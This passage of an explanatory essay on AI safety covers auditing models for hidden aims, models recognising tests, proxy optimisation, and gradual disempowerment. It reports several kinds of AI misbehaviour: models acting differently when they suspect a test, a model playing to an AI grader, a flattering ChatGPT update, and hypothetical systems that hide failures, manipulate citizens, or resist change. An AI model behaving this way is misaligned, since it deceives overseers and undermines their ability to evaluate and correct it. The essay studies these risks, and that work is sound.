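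OpenAI had less success training models on documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that models scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests whether they were trained on documents about aligned AI or misaligned AI. Any effect the documents did have tended to disappear once OpenAI trained the model to reason, while at Anthropic the benefits survived later reinforcement learning. The companies used different models, documents and later training, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

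Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was more pessimistic about Anthropic's own results in December, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May findings, which show that some training carries over better than other training and include a clear example of training that barely carried over. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

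### Would these methods find an aim that nobody planted?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their test models may be unrealistically easy to audit. Brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, but an aim that develops over a long training run may be spread more widely. The difference between 51.3% and 22.2% shows how much the method of planting an aim matters, and nobody knows which method produces aims most like natural ones.

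Auditing tools have helped to explain some faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it switched languages. This led the researchers to search for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some. However, the problem was already visible in the model's answers, and explaining a known problem is easier than discovering an aim that has not yet affected behaviour.

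Auditors may also look only for aims they can already describe. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) argued for making progress in auditing measurable. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new concepts, which cannot be scored against the old ones. Measurement is still useful for comparing tools. But researchers have to describe an aim before they can plant it, so a high score on planted aims is weak evidence that a tool can find aims nobody has thought of.

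Two independent audits of an ordinary model would give a rough estimate of how many faults they miss. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the faults on the first team's list, so if every fault is equally easy to find, its 15 are probably about half of the total. That suggests a total of about 30 faults, of which the two teams found 25 and missed five. The real total would be higher if both teams tended to miss the same difficult faults.

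### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently elsewhere. In one run of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but the autoencoder's descriptions included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of test awareness in 16 evaluations. They sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer if the description of any token referred to a test. These signs appeared in more than 5% of answers in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also appeared in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations.

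This weakens the evidence from tests such as the broader audit and those used by Kutasov and colleagues. The models they trained had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training could not have included it, but the models could still have detected how contrived it was.

Evidence from training suggests that this can affect behaviour. In some coding exercises, an AI grader judged how an earlier version of Mythos 5 presented its work, and the model showed more signs of taking the grader into account as training went on. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding internal pattern, the model less often announced that it had followed instructions or drew attention to its own good conduct. The affected habits were mostly superficial, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in bad behaviour from suppressing the pattern. The pattern was weaker in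 ordinary use, so habits that depend on it may not fully carry over from training.

Developers can make tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the questions in eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Signs that the model was aware of being tested became less common or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

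A model may have noticed a test even when the autoencoder's reading is low. On the blackmail evaluation, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model openly wrote about it, probably because the 50 sampled tokens missed the relevant passage. If only 40 tokens in a 4,000-token answer show awareness, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

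## A society run by measurable targets: Christiano's scenario and gradual disempowerment

An audit examines one model at a time. Even if every model passed, people could gradually lose control of a society whose institutions all used AI to pursue easily measured targets. In a widely discussed online post, *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

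No society has gone through this, and Christiano wrote in the comments under the post that he expected people to align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. The story describes how he thought things would most likely go wrong if they failed. The scenario in the first part of the post doesn't require AI systems that seek power for themselves, which are the subject of the second part.

### From less crime to a false sense of security

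The argument has four premises:

1. Easily measured goals are easier to pursue. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is little help to Bob in working out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether he got it right.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.
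3. Institutions come to depend on it. Those that rely on slower human judgement fall behind, so measurable targets increasingly determine where society goes.
4. People lose the ability to notice and correct the problem. For a while they improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. Eventually this becomes too complex for them, so they give the job to AI, which needs a measurable target of its own.

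Law enforcement is one of Christiano's examples. He gives only the beginning and the end, so the figures and middle steps here are invented. A city wants less crime but cannot count crimes that nobody reports, so it sets targets for reported crimes and for the share of residents who say they feel safe. An AI system plans better patrols, and reports fall from 10,000 a year to 8,000, mostly because crime itself has fallen.

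The system then finds other ways to improve the numbers. In a comment on Christiano's post, Donald Hobson suggests that it could make the crime report form longer. Reports fall to 7,000, but the city notices and restores the old form. Later the system learns that residents feel safer if they hear less about unsolved cases, and that people who complain are less likely to do so again after a friendly call. These tricks are harder to tell from good service. The city brings in a second AI system to supervise the first, and judges the second system by how much residents trust the police. In Christiano's ending, the police hide their failures, suppress complaints, and manipulate and coerce citizens. Reports might have fallen to 3,000 even though crime has returned to its original level.

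Human police have manipulated statistics too. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) notes that those who did so under CompStat, New York's system for tracking crime, were eventually caught, and argues that tampering by AI may be harder to detect. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than people. That advantage seems weaker if one system replaces a whole department, because the department's members can question each other.

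### A good that nobody counts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the harm mathematically. In the model, people value several goods, which compete for limited resources, and a machine keeps raising a score that counts only some of these goods.

Suppose a town divides 12 units of resources among roads, clinics and parks, and each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before:

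value = √roads + √clinics + √parks

Equal shares give the best possible value, √4 + √4 + √4 = 6. If the score leaves out parks, it is highest with six units each of roads and clinics and no parks, and the value falls to √6 + √6 + 0, or about 4.9. The table follows a town that starts with a lot of parkland.

| Parks | Roads and clinics, each | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
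| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 0 | 6 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Value rises at first because the town had too few roads and clinics, then falls below its starting point while the score keeps rising. Losing the last unit of parkland accounts for 0.79 of the 1.10 drop from the peak, so residents who watched only the early stages would see little cause for alarm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every good left out of its target ends up at its lowest possible level. For example, if the target counts roads but not parkland, the machine can keep raising its score by turning parkland into roads as long as any parkland remains.

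To show that people end up worse off, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition, called compactness. It roughly means that going too far in any direction either requires more resources than are available or makes the world bad. If this condition holds and the omitted good can fall far enough, value will end up below any given level. In the town, parks cannot fall below zero, so the loss cannot exceed 4.9.

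Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not show that optimisation does harm when there is a floor under the omitted good. It is too strong because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two other conditions:

- In the best affordable state, at least one omitted good is above its minimum. Maximising the score then cannot give the best result.
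- Some omitted good is above its minimum today, and every affordable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the score then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

The town in the table meets both conditions. A town that began with 11 units of parks and half a unit each of roads and clinics would meet only the first. Its starting value is about 4.73, so even losing every park would leave it slightly better off.

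These results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm arrives. They also assume that providing more of one good leaves fewer resources for the others. If parks kept the road crews healthy enough to work, a machine optimizing only for roads might still keep some parks.

### Could AI pursue vague goals too?

Christiano's scenario becomes less likely if AI gets better at vague goals as quickly as at measurable ones. He wrote before millions of people had chatbots that could discuss questions such as whether to vote for Alice. Anthropic trained AI on written ethical reasons, and the effects carried over to unfamiliar situations, which suggests that developers can aim at more than a simple score. But the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users suggests an easily collected score can still displace a vaguer aim.

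Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, agree that AI can help people measure things they could not measure before. But in their economic model, more computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate while checking the results still takes human time, so the gap widens between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify.

Suppose checking one result takes ten minutes, so a person can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If agents produce 100 results a day, that person can check 48% of them, and if they produce 1,000, 4.8%. The software company whose developers doubled their output with AI had a milder version of this problem.

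Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars but delivers less and less of what people want. Firms would have reason to use unchecked AI because they would keep the profits while others bore much of the risk. Automating junior jobs would also leave fewer people with the experience to check the AI's work. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but they might share the same blind spots.

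This is a theory, and nobody has measured the gap across an economy. But it strengthens Christiano's argument, because it would apply even to goals that people know how to measure, if measuring them properly cost too much.

### Would anyone put things right?

People often notice bad measures and replace them. Hobson argued that a system learning by trial and error has to make mistakes before it learns to hide them. The police system would cause several scandals before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and each scandal would make people more reluctant to rely on it.

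*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises later scenarios of gradual decline for including feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. These scenarios depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, though people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause upheaval itself, which could reverse some trends and suddenly accelerate others.

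Clarke gives five reasons why correction might fail all the same:

- Competition punishes those who act first. A police chief who gave up a biased prediction tool might see reported crime rise and lose the job.
- People who profit from a bad measure lobby to keep it.
- There is genuine doubt about whether things are getting worse, since people may be richer and most published figures improving.
- Society may no longer be able to function without the systems.
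- The systems themselves may oppose attempts to change them.

Clarke compares this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war, and the Māori lost much of their control over their own future. The comparison shows how sensible individual choices can add up to a collective loss. It is less useful for the last stage, because the British had aims of their own, and the first part of Christiano's scenario does not require AI systems to have any.

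Jedlička's criticism shows that decline is not inevitable, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but he thinks they would be badly directed because people would have only a vague sense of what was wrong. He also thinks countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Even a scheme as simple as Robodebt ran for four years before a court helped end it.

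### The production web

Another objection, which Carl Shulman raised in a comment on Christiano's post, is that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to align AI better and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media feeds. On this view, society would either recover or lose control almost completely, and would not stay in between for long.

This is a strong objection to Christiano's scenario, which assumes that people have not learned to make AI do what they intend. It is weaker against the story Andrew Critch tells in his 2021 forum post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the story, companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms in construction, materials and utilities increasingly trade with each other, until this "production web" can run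 without any outside firms. Almost all the workers retire on generous terms. Goods are so cheap that regulators who look for harm to consumers find none. By the time people agree that the firms no longer serve them, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. Both versions end the same way as the original, because competition drives the process whichever firm or machine takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

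Suppose two firms each have a loyal AI chief executive, and each board decides whether to review its decisions. Reviews take time.

| | Rival reviews | Rival skips reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | earns 10 | earns 4 |
| Firm skips reviews | earns 12 | earns 7 |

Each firm earns more by skipping the reviews, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and earn 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept them. This happens without either AI disobeying anyone. Loyal AI might help the two firms negotiate and enforce an agreement, in which case aligning it would also solve part of the competition problem.

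The least convincing part of Critch's story is its ending, in which machines use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive. Firms whose AI acted even roughly in its owners' interests would have a strong reason to prevent this, and Critch does not explain which decisions would lead to it.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts, and partly because institutions need people. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is easy to overlook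 because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Take an invented government that cares only about revenue and has 12 units to divide between machines and schools. While machines need skilled workers to run them,

revenue = √(machines × schools)

The government earns the most revenue, 6 units, by spending six units on schools and six on machines. If AI can do the workers' jobs, revenue might equal the amount spent on machines. The government would then spend all 12 units on machines and nothing on schools, and its revenue would double. It had funded schools only because it needed what they produced.

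Either this danger or the one Christiano describes could arise without the other. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could measure their welfare perfectly and have no reason to act on the results, while one that needed every worker could still run the country by bad targets. Better measures, or AI that follows its users' intentions more closely, would help with Christiano's problem, but Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly.

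"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps on state payments, but have less and less say over what the economy produces or how the state governs. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get basic necessities such as land and energy because AI firms can pay more for them.

The best existing comparison is with rentier states, which live off revenue such as oil rents and so depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia, whose citizens have a fairly high standard of living but little political power. Their situation looks more like relative disempowerment. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so losing the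 need for citizens' taxes does not automatically end democracy. But Norway still depends on its people for labour and defence, and AI could replace them in both roles.

Institutions do not always keep each other in check. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Some remedies also shift people's dependence from one institution to another. If the state paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, people would no longer need firms to employ them, but they would depend on a government that did not need them.

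*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether those votes would still have much effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Depending on AI need not lead to either loss. The right to vote matters most for getting influence back, provided a new government could change what the machines do.

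### Measuring a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several kinds of indicator. Economists could track AI's share of national income separately from labour's and capital's, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Others could track how much popular culture people create, how complex laws have become, and how much elections and other democratic processes still influence what governments do. Some of these would be hard to interpret, because laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and a manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it would count as a human decision-maker.

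The best data so far are about individuals. In conversations that Claude users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe risks to users' judgement became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They could not tell why, but different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they suggest how such cases could affect society. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the AI had steered the work away from what the people on those teams valued.

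Not every lost skill is a loss of power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where they want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formula that fits this distinction, for a person who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the adviser

The person's original goals determine how much each outcome is worth. If someone could have reached 10 alone and can now expect 7, the index is 3. With a good adviser, they might expect 12, which makes the index −2. In the model, under certain assumptions, what people can be sure of achieving without the advice shrinks as the adviser gains influence. The model does not cover advisers who change what people want, which is the larger worry with flattery and political persuasion.

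*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) simulates how institutions might lose the capacity to govern, and how long different safeguards would delay the point of no return. It assumes they lose 8% of their capacity a year, and tests rates from 3% to 15%. Capacity would halve in about eight years at a steady 8%, 23 years at 3%, and just over four years at 15%. The rates come from research on topics such as outsourcing and skill loss, not from governments that use AI. The simulation can help compare safeguards, but its dates are only as reliable as the assumed rates.

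### Safeguards and the evidence to look for

| Premise | Proposed safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Measured goals crowd out others | Revise the measures regularly, and limit how fast AI can act on them | Somebody has to notice what the measures leave out |
| AI produces more than people can check | Fund better checking, and make firms liable for harm | AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check |
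| Competition forces firms and states to hand over control | Agree limits between firms and between countries | Anyone who breaks the agreement gains an advantage |
| States stop needing their citizens | Require human oversight, and make democratic processes faster and more representative | Formal powers may have little effect |
| People can no longer reverse course | Keep enough people able to run essential services without AI | This costs money even when nothing goes wrong |

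Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the first safeguard can work in theory. The town could forbid the machine to touch the parks while it improved the roads and clinics. The town could also keep changing the score to count whatever residents currently lack most, as long as the machine worked slowly enough for residents to react. Neth objects that this requires the town to measure every good, including those it left out of the score because it could not measure them. A simpler rule is to stop the machine when life gets worse, but the harm may appear late or have a cause other than the machine.

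Supporters of a token tax, which is a tax on AI use, want governments to pass one before those governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for people's incomes, but it would also give governments revenue that does not depend on citizens' work, which is the weakness of a rentier state. It would therefore need to give citizens firm legal rights to a share of the money, and those rights would be easier to win while governments still need workers.

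To help test Christiano's scenario, researchers could compare reported crime in the police example with anonymous victim surveys and hospital admissions for assault. If reports fell by 40% while the other figures stayed level, reported crime would have failed as a measure. One such failure is ordinary Goodhart's law, but in Christiano's scenario similar gaps open in many unrelated institutions, and each repair lasts less time than the one before. If repairs last, or if AI helps people find the gaps sooner, that would be evidence against the scenario.

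The best evidence on gradual disempowerment would come from countries where labour's share of income falls furthest. If their governments grow less responsive to voters and benefits lag behind national wealth, that would support the argument. The argument would be weaker if those countries stay as democratic as others and their citizens secure a steady share of the income from AI. Growing prosperity alone would not count against either scenario, because in both, people can get richer for years while losing influence.
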